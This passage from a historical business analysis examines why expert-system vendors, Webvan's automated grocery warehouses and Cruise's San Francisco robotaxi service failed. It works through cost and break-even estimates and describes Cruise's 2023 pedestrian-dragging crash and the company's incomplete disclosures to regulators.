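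So the program needed a permanent staff. DEC planned a group of 12 for its first year, most of them new to AI, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie-Mellon to take over. Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually set up its own training, a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

### Outside the narrow domain

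XCON at first had no rules about rooms, so it laid out every computer in a straight line, as if the room were endlessly long, and could not work out the exact length of some cables. A human beginner would have asked how big the room was. Engineers call this weakness brittleness. A brittle program performs well within its subject but becomes unreliable at the edge of it, often without warning the user.

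Expert systems were brittle because of the way people built their rules. MYCIN, for example, had rules that connected symptoms with diseases but no model of how a disease causes its symptoms, so it could not fall back on physiology in a strange case, as a doctor can. Its rules also did not record where they stopped being valid, which Bobrow and colleagues point out was common. In such a system, an answer based on rules that don't fit the case can look exactly like a good one.

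Adding rules for the missing common sense helps only a little. A rule about the size of the room needs others about doors, pillars and people who have to walk past, with no obvious place to stop. Bobrow and colleagues called common sense a "tar pit" and advised builders to avoid it. They recommended routine tasks that take a specialist an hour or two, because shorter tasks were hardly worth automating and longer ones needed too much knowledge.

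Even within those limits, a system could fail for reasons that had little to do with its rules. At Xerox, researchers spent three months on a prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit that was consuming 30 to 50 percent of a repair group's resources. Work then stopped for three months. By the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that a technician could repair by swapping its single circuit board, so the system was no longer needed. Schlumberger, an oil-services company, learned late in a project that the specialist whose knowledge it had captured worked quite differently from several colleagues. Some systems solved a problem that took up little of the user's day. Senator observes that automatic diagnosis did not help doctors much, because diagnosis is only a small part of their job.

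### Selling the tools

XCON's success became widely known around 1982, just as Japan announced a national programme of AI research, and American companies and the government hurried to respond. Feigenbaum helped found two of the best-known vendors, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group were their main rivals. The vendors' chief product was the shell, an inference engine with an empty rule base and software for filling it.

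Expert-system vendors promised that any large company could capture the knowledge of its best people in software. Butler Cox (1987), a British consultancy's report to senior managers, described expert systems as a current business opportunity and prescribed immediate steps. The Los Angeles Times' *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988) reviewed a book on the subject that Feigenbaum had co-written, and the reviewer was convinced that AI was dramatically changing how some big American corporations worked. Teknowledge was the most hyped of the vendors, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, by a former Wall Street analyst who had earned a bonus for helping the company raise money. Its demonstration program used 40 rules to give advice about wine.

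The shell was a small part of the cost of an expert system. In 1989 the more advanced tools, written in the programming language Lisp, sold for an average of about $23,000. XCON had taken more than 50 person-years to develop. If a person-year cost $100,000 with overheads, the labour cost more than $5 million, and the tool would have been less than half a percent of the total. Even a free shell would have made little difference to a customer's decision. Feigenbaum described the mistake at the 2018 meeting: "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

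The tools were also hard to use. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, recalled that customers of its product ART usually began by turning off the advanced features because they did not understand them. Teknowledge had some successes when its own staff did the work. One client, GM's finance company GMAC, had only two people who could tell from a car dealer's books that the dealer was heading for bankruptcy. Before Teknowledge had finished a program to do this, one dealer's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. Staff ran the unfinished program on that dealer's old books and found that it would have detected the problem about a year before the collapse. But Teknowledge needed Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI to build such systems, and there were few of them.

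Early sales were a poor guide to what ordinary businesses would buy. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that a month after its product shipped, the company was taking in a million dollars a month, which he called "an illusion because it was all early adopters". Federal agencies were spending heavily on the new technology, and the research departments of large firms were buying copies to try out. Once the trials were over, many customers found the tools too expensive or decided to do the work themselves.

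The vendors then had to sell to corporate computing departments, which ran the systems their companies depended on and feared any failure. When Feigenbaum tried to move IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group into the company's main operations, the manager in charge thought Feigenbaum was crazy to want Lisp on the company's computer. Expert systems often needed data from the computing departments' machines, so a program that could not run alongside them tended to remain an experiment.

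### Lisp machines and cheap workstations

The hardware companies made a more expensive bet. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, in which the computer often cannot tell whether a piece of data is a number, a word or a list until the program is running. Ordinary computers of the time needed extra instructions to check. Former members of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory founded Symbolics in 1980. It sold computers with special circuits that made these checks during the calculation. Lisp Machines, Inc., from the same laboratory, and Texas Instruments sold similar ones. The machines cost tens of thousands of dollars or more and came with excellent software for writing and correcting programs.

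Then Sun, Apollo and others began selling general-purpose workstations to engineers, designers and banks as well as to AI researchers. The cost of designing a computer is fixed, so a $30 million design would add $10,000 to the price of each machine if the maker sold 3,000, but only $300 if it sold 100,000. The makers of ordinary workstations could therefore charge less and still pay for a faster model sooner. After a few generations, their machines could run Lisp fast enough without the special circuits.

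Customers could also switch machines without giving up their programs. By 1990 the software company Lucid sold a version of Lisp for machines from Sun, IBM, Apollo and several others, and IntelliCorp's main product, KEE, ran on it. Lisp Machines, Inc. had gone bankrupt in 1987. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's yearly review, estimated that Lisp workstations still made up about a fifth of the hardware in use for expert systems, but that customers had bought most of them before 1989. By then Symbolics was turning to software. Lisp machines had hardly mattered in British business, where d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found mostly simple systems built with shells on personal computers.

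Like the American robot makers that had built their businesses around GM's plans, Symbolics and its rivals depended on customers' enthusiasm for one technology and had little else to sell when it faded. Yet XCON, the showcase of that technology, had never needed their machines and ran on DEC's own ordinary computers. The Lisp version of XCON's engine took about 15 minutes of computing for each order, so DEC had it rewritten in another language, which tests suggested would cut the time to about a minute and a half.

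### How many of the systems lasted

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) examined what happened to the programs themselves, which the sellers' troubles alone cannot show. He used a telephone survey to trace a subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and record what had become of each by 1992. About a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by their owners.

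Gill attributes the short lives of many systems mainly to management rather than to missed technical or economic goals. Users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, the company had other priorities, or nobody had managed the change from building the system to maintaining it. GM's failure was similar, in that the machinery often mattered less than the people around it. But the technology also contributed. If a rule base needs constant rewriting by people who take a year to train, losing two of them can make it unusable. A less demanding technology would have lasted under the same management.

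There is also no comparison group. Companies abandon plenty of ordinary software within five years, and without knowing how much, nobody can say whether a survival rate of one in three was unusually low. A catalogue may also favour the systems their makers were keenest to advertise, which need not be the ones people used most.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, published in 1996, gives a more favorable picture. It found published records of 440 business systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. Nearly all the papers dated from 1986 or later, so reports of working systems were accumulating while the early vendors declined. However, people rarely publish articles about systems that nobody uses, and a system in use when the article appeared may have been abandoned two years later. The two surveys are compatible, since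 companies could build many useful expert systems even though a large share of them did not last.

The market forecasts were much further off. Gill reports that forecasters predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller, or roughly $400 million. Cutter Information Corp. estimated the income of American tool vendors, including consulting, at $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989. This measure is narrower because it excludes hardware and everything that companies built for themselves. Forecasts for a single year were also too high. The newsletter had expected vendors to sell 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but they sold about 237.

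### The pioneers' explanations

At the 2018 meeting, the founders disagreed about what had gone wrong. Several blamed management. IntelliCorp had gone through five chief executives, and Feigenbaum thought AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract the best ones. Peter Friedland, also from IntelliCorp, argued that most young technology companies disappear or get bought anyway. The moderator, Burt Grad, disagreed, arguing that companies selling relational databases, another new kind of software, had started at about the same time, and although many of them had also vanished, their industry had become enormous.

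Paul Harmon, who had edited the trade newsletter, thought the companies failed because the market had never existed. In early 1990 he had announced that "the AI winter is over", meaning the slump in funding and interest that followed the boom, and had predicted several prosperous years. By 2018 he thought the idea of every company running several expert systems had been wrong from the start, since the demand had still not appeared after three decades. Lenat and Friedland flatly disagreed. They had founded or helped to run such companies, so it was more comfortable for them to blame their choice of executives than a lack of demand.

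Prices offer a way to test Harmon's view. If the only problem with expert systems had been their price, sales should have taken off when the tools and hardware became cheap. By the end of 1989, VP-Expert, a shell for ordinary personal computers, cost $249 and had sold some 60,000 copies. But many went to schools, total income from small tools fell, and no boom in serious applications followed. Collecting the knowledge was as expensive as ever. Feigenbaum had once asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan, an AI enthusiast, what message to take home to the Americans, and was told that the knowledge was too hard to get.

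The vendors were early in expecting computers to give expert advice, but waiting would not have made their method work. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, as Senator notes, which avoids interviewing specialists and writing down every rule. They are a different technology, and better expert-system shells would not have led to them.

The companies did not collapse at once but survived by shrinking or changing. Thomas Haigh, a historian at the meeting, had expected to hear about failures like Webvan and was surprised that most of the firms had real customers and revenues of $10 million to $30 million. Teknowledge merged with a company that had begun as a robot maker and turned to custom software. Inference moved into customer relationship management software and lasted until it was acquired in 1999. Carnegie Group was sold in 1998, and IntelliCorp kept going until 2019.

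The technology of the expert-system companies survived better than the companies did. Feigenbaum remembered that some people from Oracle, the database company, attended a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s and had concluded by the afternoon coffee break that they could put all of the technology inside their own product. Rule processing did become a feature of Oracle's databases and of others, where it worked directly on the data that stand-alone expert systems had struggled to reach. Some of the old vendors later sold their engines as "business rules" software, mainly to banks and government agencies, and Wells Fargo at one time had about 300 people working on such rules. These customers had already written their procedures down in manuals, so nobody had to extract them from specialists.

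## Webvan's automated grocery warehouses

Most expert-system vendors could shrink when customers failed to appear, because they owned little besides software. Webvan also had too few customers, but it had put hundreds of millions of dollars into warehouses and vans. Louis Borders, co-founder of the Borders bookstore chain, started the company in 1996, and it began delivering groceries around San Francisco Bay in June 1999. It closed in July 2001 after losing about $830 million, according to FleetOwner's *Webvan Files Bankruptcy, Online Grocery Market Wobbles*.

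### From the order to the doorstep

Customers chose their groceries on Webvan's website and picked a half-hour delivery slot. According to *Webvan*, a set of Georgia Tech teaching notes, customers had to order by 8 p.m. the day before, workers began filling the orders at 10 p.m., and the groceries left the warehouse by 7 a.m. An average order contained about 25 different products. Some 60 percent of these could stay at room temperature and the rest needed chilling or freezing, so the warehouse had a separate zone for each.

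In a conventional warehouse, workers walk along the shelves with a trolley. Webvan's machinery brought the shelves to the worker, who stood among motorised carousels holding 8,900 items while lights showed which ones to take. Conveyor belts carried the customer's crate from one worker to the next. Webvan expected each worker to pick 450 items an hour, nearly ten times as many as a person with a trolley, according to a trade-press report in Coriolis Research's market study *eGrocery* (2000). In practice the carousels may have handled less than half of the products in an order, because heavy, frozen and fast-selling goods did not suit them. The logistics consultancy Groenewout gives this estimate without citing a source in its article *Was Webvan the Hindenburg of the dot-com era?*

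Large trucks took the crates from each warehouse to 12 to 15 small depots up to 60 miles away. Workers there moved the crates straight into vans, which served addresses within about ten miles, and couriers handed over the groceries at the door. This let a single warehouse in Oakland cover the whole San Francisco Bay Area.

### Why the warehouses had to be so large

Supermarket customers pick their own groceries and drive them home. Webvan had to pay people to do both, yet it delivered orders above $50 for free. It planned to cover the cost with the labour that its machines saved. In April 1999 its finance chief put the machines' advantage at 10 percentage points of profit margin. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Webvan*, lecture notes for a course on operations, estimates that delivery would have added costs of nearly 10 percent of sales, even with a warehouse at full capacity. On those figures, the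 savings from automation would have only just covered the cost of delivery.

The saving also depended on volume, since the machinery was a fixed cost. In the prospectus for its share sale, Webvan assumed that each warehouse would handle 8,000 orders a day averaging $103, or about $300 million a year, as much as 18 to 20 supermarkets sell. SupplyChainBrain's *Webvan* reports that a warehouse cost about $35 million and would employ 900 to 1,000 people, compared with 2,200 to 2,700 in 18 supermarkets.

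The number of orders at which a warehouse breaks even is:

orders per day = daily fixed cost ÷ (gross margin per order − variable cost per order)

Gross margin is what remains of the customer's payment after Webvan pays for the groceries. Variable cost is the added cost of picking and delivering one more order.

Springer (2000), in *Webvan Misses Goal, Stock Falls to New Low*, reported that the Oakland warehouse was handling 2,350 orders a day averaging $105. It needed between 3,300 and 3,500 orders of $110 a day to cover its cash costs. In the first quarter of 2000 Webvan's gross margin was 25.4 percent of sales, or about $28 on a $110 order. A van and its courier cost $20 to $24 an hour. Webvan had planned on five deliveries an hour, at a little over $4 each, but its vans managed only 2.2 to 2.4, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so each delivery cost about $10. Picking and packing may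 have added another $5, but this is a guess because the accounts combine those costs with the rest of distribution. On that assumption, each order contributed $13 towards the fixed cost, and a break-even point of 3,400 orders implies a fixed cost of about $44,000 a day.

With that estimate the formula shows how much each assumption mattered:

| Conditions at the warehouse | Orders a day to break even |
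|---|---|
| $110 orders, 2.3 deliveries an hour | 3,400 |
| $91 orders, as in early 2000 | 5,400 |
| $110 orders, five deliveries an hour, as planned | 2,400 |
| $110 orders, 2.3 deliveries an hour, and $35 million for the warehouse spread over ten years | 4,100 |

If the vans had worked at the planned rate, the Oakland warehouse would almost have covered its cash costs with the orders it already had. But a van can make five deliveries an hour only if its customers live close together and want their groceries at similar times. Having too few customers therefore left the machines idle and made every delivery more expensive.

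The estimate may be too favorable to Webvan. The company's quarterly report to the SEC for early 2000 lists distribution costs of $20.3 million, or $114 an order, against a gross margin of $23 an order. Those costs come to about $223,000 a day, while the break-even point Webvan gave in October implies only about $95,000. Webvan probably spent some of the difference on preparing a second warehouse in Atlanta, and it may have cut costs by October. But if Oakland alone had cost $223,000 a day, the gross margin on even 8,000 orders of $103 would not have covered it.

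Webvan's own figures for Oakland in 2000 and early 2001 were all below a third of capacity. Popular accounts are unreliable on this point. Groenewout, for example, reports that Webvan's warehouses ran at half capacity.

### From the Bechtel contract to bankruptcy

In July 1999, about a month after its first deliveries, Webvan signed a contract with the engineering company Bechtel to build warehouses across the country. Bechtel (1999) expected the spending to exceed $1 billion. The contract, which Law Insider reproduces, is much less binding than the billion-dollar order that later accounts often describe. It covers "up to" 26 warehouses, lets Webvan choose the cities, and requires a separate notice from Webvan before work starts on each one, so Webvan could have built two and stopped.

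Webvan was raising money faster than it was gaining orders. That summer the Oakland warehouse handled about 490 orders a day, averaging $71. In the same months investors put in $275 million, valuing Webvan at about $4.3 billion, while Winn-Dixie, with more than 1,100 supermarkets, was worth $6 billion, according to CNNfn's *Webvan raises $275M* (1999). In November Webvan raised another $375 million by selling shares to the public at $15. They closed at $24.88 on the first day, which made the company worth $7.9 billion, according to The Seattle Times' *HomeGrocer Webvan a timeline* (2001). Its sales in the previous quarter had been $3.8 million. When Webvan's managers presented the offering, they forecast growing losses through 2001, so the buyers knew that profits were distant (CNNfn's *Webvan's IPO checks out*, 1999).

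Within weeks Webvan had leased sites near Chicago, Seattle, Dallas and Washington, and early in 2000 it added Baltimore, Denver, Philadelphia and northern New Jersey. *Webvan*, a Stanford business-school case (Barnett and Sigg, 2005), describes the board meeting that followed. Sales at the first warehouse were growing on schedule, and the board decided to expand faster than the published plan, which called for warehouses in 28 metropolitan areas within three years.

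Webvan's own test for a warehouse was whether it covered its cash costs after five quarters. Oakland would reach that point in the autumn of 2000, but the board sped up expansion more than six months earlier, when it had evidence about sales but none yet about profit. *Webvan (B)* (Barnett and Bose, 2007) lists the company's goals for 2000, which included checking that its systems worked at higher volumes, achieving good margins, and building quickly in new markets. A more cautious company would have achieved the first two before attempting the third.

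Webvan hurried partly because it feared rivals, mainly Peapod and HomeGrocer, as Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco* explains. It also had large overheads to cover. In the first quarter of 2000 it spent $32.5 million on administration, software and marketing, or about $358,000 a day. By the arithmetic above, a full warehouse whose vans made five deliveries an hour would have had about $90,000 a day left over, so Webvan would have needed four of them to cover its overheads. That meant operating in several cities, but the overheads were so large because Webvan had been planning for several cities.

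In June 2000 Webvan agreed to buy HomeGrocer for $1.2 billion in shares. HomeGrocer had sold more groceries than Webvan in 1999, from warehouses less than a third as large. It also had cash from selling shares shortly before internet stocks crashed that April, and analysts told Supermarket News that competition for cash was a major reason for the merger. Together the two companies lost $107 million on sales of $46 million in the second quarter.

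Webvan then moved HomeGrocer's sites to its own technology, finishing a month ahead of schedule. The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001) reported that HomeGrocer's warehouse in Fullerton, California, had been taking in more cash than it spent while it still used HomeGrocer's system. Webvan replaced that system with the one from a warehouse that had failed to do so. HomeGrocer's founder, who was not a neutral source, believed that other HomeGrocer sites had also been on the way to taking in more cash than they spent.

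After the merger Webvan slowed its expansion. It postponed the Baltimore and New Jersey openings by at least six months and started serving more distant towns from existing warehouses. In October it admitted that Oakland had missed the five-quarter target, and the share price fell to $1.22. Its cash fell from $212 million to $115 million in the first three months of 2001, as InternetNews' *Internet Grocer Seeks an Angel* reported, and the auditor doubted that the company could continue. In April George Shaheen, the chief executive, resigned and Webvan closed the Atlanta warehouse. It stopped all deliveries on 9 July. Four days later, according to the balance sheet in Webvan's *Form 8-K* (2001), it had $20 million in cash and $284 million in property and equipment, at book value.

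### Tesco and Peapod

Tesco, the largest British supermarket chain, sold groceries online in the same years without building dedicated warehouses. strategy+business' *Sweeping Webvan into the Dustbin of History*, written just after the bankruptcy, describes how Tesco employees walked round the shops with a special trolley, filling up to six customers' orders at once. Tesco charged £5 an order, which covered most of the extra cost of picking and delivery, and said the service made a profit.

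In the formula, Tesco's additional fixed cost was close to zero, so it could break even on very few orders. It hired more pickers when demand grew, and would have lost only some trolleys and vans if demand had disappeared. But pickers get in the way of other shoppers and make more mistakes than a purpose-built warehouse would, and the picking cost per order barely falls as volume grows. Only a company that already had shops, suppliers and regular customers could use this method.

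Peapod, which started in 1989, had no shops. Its staff picked customers' orders from the shelves of ordinary supermarkets, and it charged a premium for the service. It sold $73 million of groceries in 1999, over five times as much as Webvan. But it paid more for its goods than supermarket chains did, its sales had not grown for more than a year, and it was losing about $5 million a quarter, according to InternetNews' *Webvan Awaits Wall Street Ride*. Its low fixed costs kept its losses small but did not make it profitable. When it ran short of money in 2000, it had to sell parts of the business and then a majority stake to Ahold.

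Coriolis Research describes a sequence in which an online grocer picks orders in shops, then moves to a simple warehouse where people do the picking, and automates once it has enough orders. Webvan started at the last stage, while Peapod was at the second by late 2000. Peapod's chief executive, Marc van Gelder, said in July 2000 that "you have to prove you have a profitable model" before expanding.

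### Demand, fixed costs or funding?

Analysts at the time mostly blamed weak demand, and the order figures support that view. The Oakland warehouse averaged about 2,000 orders a day in early 2000, 2,350 in the autumn and 2,160 in early 2001, so its order volume had stopped growing at little more than a quarter of capacity.

Many households tried Webvan, but they ordered too rarely to fill its warehouse. By the spring of 2000 it had 87,000 active customers, or 3.1 percent of the households in the region. If each had shopped weekly, as Webvan's plan assumed, 2 percent would have been enough. They ordered about eight times a year instead, and at that rate Webvan would have needed 13 percent. Americans visited warehouse clubs about as often as Webvan's customers ordered, but they went to ordinary supermarkets 90 times a year.

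About half of the people who tried Webvan never ordered again. Repeat customers averaged only 3.4 orders a quarter at the end of 2000, according to *Webvan's Survival Plan*, and Doug Herrington, Webvan's marketing chief, pointed out that they bought far more groceries elsewhere. Herrington was later one of several former Webvan managers at Amazon's grocery service, according to the South China Morning Post's *Webvan rises from the dead*.

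Webvan was partly responsible for its low number of orders. It was short of drivers at busy times, and a customer who wanted a 6 p.m. delivery might have to wait days for a slot. When sales fell short at the end of 2000, Shaheen blamed these capacity problems, a cut in marketing and a general slowdown in shopping. High prices were not the obstacle, since a newspaper's 1999 comparison of 25 items found Webvan cheaper than ordinary supermarkets, with delivery included. If it had charged what its service cost, it would probably have had even fewer orders.

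Even so, 2,350 orders a day at $105 each come to about $90 million a year, roughly the sales of six supermarkets. Many businesses could survive on that, but Webvan had paid for a warehouse that needed the sales of nearly twenty. This supports blaming fixed costs, as does HomeGrocer's success at Fullerton.

A smaller warehouse would not necessarily have solved the problem. If it had halved Oakland's fixed cost to $22,000 a day, but workers with trolleys had cost $2.50 more per order than the machines, it would have needed about 2,400 orders a day to break even, assuming an average order of $105. That was almost exactly Oakland's actual volume. If the extra labour had cost $5 per order, it would have needed 3,300, hardly better than before. Delivery took so much of the margin that it left little to pay for any kind of warehouse.

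The collapse of dot-com funding explains when Webvan went bankrupt better than it explains why. Webvan raised a total of about $800 million, according to GlobeSt's *Webvan Group Drives Off Into Sunset* (2001). But it planned to spend more than $1 billion on warehouses and expected large losses, so it needed more money from investors before it made a profit. When they refused, it had only a few months left. In the spring of 2001 Webvan still expected to need outside money for more than a year, and its sales had fallen for two straight quarters, from $87.4 million to $84.2 million and then $77.2 million. Part of the fall came from its own cuts, but investors had little reason to expect a recovery.

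The boom did at least as much harm as the crash, because it let Webvan expand without passing its own test. The analyst Barry Stouffer wrote in February 2000 that Webvan's managers had "determined in advance, without experience, that they have the right model". He worried that they were spending a lot of capital to save a little labour and that demand might not appear, but he still advised his clients to buy the shares.

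### Whether a slower Webvan would have survived

Slower expansion would have saved money. On the estimate above, Oakland fell short of breaking even in cash by about $17,000 a day in the autumn of 2000, or $6 million a year. That annual shortfall stays between $4 million and $8 million for any picking cost from nothing to $10 an order. The whole company, including HomeGrocer, lost $120 million in that quarter. Even if Oakland cost $223,000 a day, its loss would have been just under $60 million a year. Webvan could have lasted for years on the money it had raised if it had kept to one warehouse and a small head office.

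Webvan could have used those years to change the design. By the autumn of 2000 it knew how seldom its customers ordered, and it could have built the next warehouse to suit them or charged more for delivery. Waiting for Oakland to fill up would have been less promising, because the number of orders had stopped rising by early 2001, even though larger orders and lower costs had reduced the break-even point to about 3,000 orders a day. In their strategy+business article, the consultants Nicholas Hodson and Tim Laseter thought that Webvan would have struggled even without its excesses, because its costs were higher than a supermarket's and most shoppers would not pay for the convenience.

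A cautious Webvan might also have raised much less. Investors valued it at billions of dollars because it promised to reach every large American city, and they had little interest in Peapod, which was already selling far more groceries. Streamline, an online grocer near Boston, was more patient. In September 2000 its president, Edward Albertian, said the company would expand only after its existing operation made a profit, and it shut down two months later. Peapod survived because Ahold, which already owned supermarkets, covered its losses.

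## Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco

Webvan's investors lost money and its employees lost their jobs because of the company's haste. Cruise, a San Francisco company that ran driverless taxis, also harmed someone outside the firm. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street, adding to the harm she had already suffered. GM, whose robot factories had disappointed it in the 1980s, had bought Cruise in 2016 and still owned about 79 percent of it in 2023. Fourteen months after the accident, GM stopped funding the business.

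### Permits and targets

Two state agencies regulate robotaxi companies in California, and San Francisco had no vote in their decisions. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may use public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services and decides whether the company may charge fares. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars in advance, but it investigates defects and collects crash reports.

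Cruise began carrying passengers without a driver in September 2021 and began charging them in June 2022. The CPUC at first limited the paid service to about 30 cars, part of the city and the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC nevertheless voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco.

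A group of Cruise cars stalled and blocked a street the night after the vote, and a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet in the city, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

In 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030, and it later set a target of $1 billion for 2025. If a ride costs $20 and a car gives 20 rides a day, earning $1 billion a year requires nearly 7,000 cars. Cruise had about 950 in the autumn of 2023. It had permits in Phoenix, was preparing to serve Austin, and had looked at Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In its annual report for 2022, GM said Cruise aimed to deliver its service "as soon as possible", with safety as the condition for growth.

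The cars did not yet save much labour. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that remote staff had to help each car every 2.5 to 5 miles. An ordinary taxi needs one driver per shift. Cruise was expanding and expected the economics to improve later, as Webvan had when it leased sites in new cities before its Oakland warehouse had covered its costs.

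### The crash

The crash is unusually well documented. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse what the car did. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with some technical passages blacked out.

At about 9:30 p.m. a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light changed, both crossed the intersection. On the far side a woman was crossing the road against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her without braking. Its driver later fled. Exponent's timeline gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

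| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is moving at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in front of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again, reaching 7.7 mph |
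| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, with her still underneath |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed. People need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and she landed only 0.78 seconds ahead of the car. But before the impact, the software did not predict that either the woman or the Nissan would enter the car's lane, even though it had tracked both correctly and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. The car sped up slightly, to 19.1 mph, before it braked. Some human drivers would have slowed on seeing the first collision, and Exponent thought earlier braking might have made the second less severe.

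The car's response after the collision is harder to excuse. After a collision, the software used the object's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had hit it. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.

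Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape because a car stopped in traffic is a danger. The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove forward to find a place to stop. If the car had classified the impact correctly or its map had been right, it would have stayed where it was.

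The car also had no reliable way of detecting a person underneath it. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Cruise had programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop. This one stopped after 20 feet because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

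### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's first public statement, at 12:53 a.m., blamed the Nissan and did not mention the dragging, which its writers did not yet know about. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an internal chat that the robotaxi had moved again after stopping. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 employees, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to correct the statement. For much of the day the communications team kept telling reporters that the robotaxi had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact, though some of the team's senior members knew by then that this was false.

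Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, and to answer any questions. The officials had very different experiences of this.

| Agency | On 3 October | When it had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Wood's connection failed during the video, and he stopped it after the first impact and did not resume | The same afternoon |
| California DMV | Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the officials saw | 13 October |
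| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging; Cruise says it offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst denies it | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Saw the whole video several times and asked why the car had moved | Watched it on 3 October |

No one from Cruise raised the dragging in any of these meetings, although a colleague's notes from preparing for the NHTSA call had recorded it as the "biggest issue candidly". The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement only from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting remembered playing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer could not establish which account was right. Quinn Emanuel thought the dispute did not matter, because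 Cruise should have told the officials about the dragging in words.

Cruise's written crash reports were worse, because they left out the dragging until 3 November. NHTSA requires a company to report a crash within a day, describing events before, during and after it, and to update the report on the tenth day. Cruise had left these reports largely to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. In his second report, a week later, he wrote that there was nothing to add. Cruise added the dragging only after GM had pressed it to do so, and a day after describing the movement in a recall filing.

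Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, partly because it thought Cruise was unlikely to have sent the full video to one agency while hiding it from another. But former colleagues recalled that an employee who had attended the DMV meeting was relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging. Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm was working for both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The firm also interviewed no regulators.

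In November 2024, Cruise resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not establish which individuals intended what. It does make it hard to blame the omission on a poor internet connection.

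### Suspension, penalties and closure

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, and on 2 November it recalled all 950 of its driving systems. By then it had written a software update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 19 November. In December the company dismissed much of its senior leadership and cut 24 percent of its staff. By late January, 11 employees directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators had left. According to Fortune (2024), GM had let Cruise run largely independently but then replaced nearly all its management.

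The official penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, and to give NHTSA its benchmarks for deciding whether to expand or shrink operations. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the criminal case cost another $500,000 and ended in a three-year agreement under which prosecutors would drop the charge if Cruise kept its terms. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 and later settled for $112,500. The pedestrian, who had suffered life-threatening injuries, reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to ArcaMax.

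Cruise put cars back on the road in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but it never resumed driverless service. On 10 December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It planned to move Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance features for its own cars and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

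### Waymo's staged expansion

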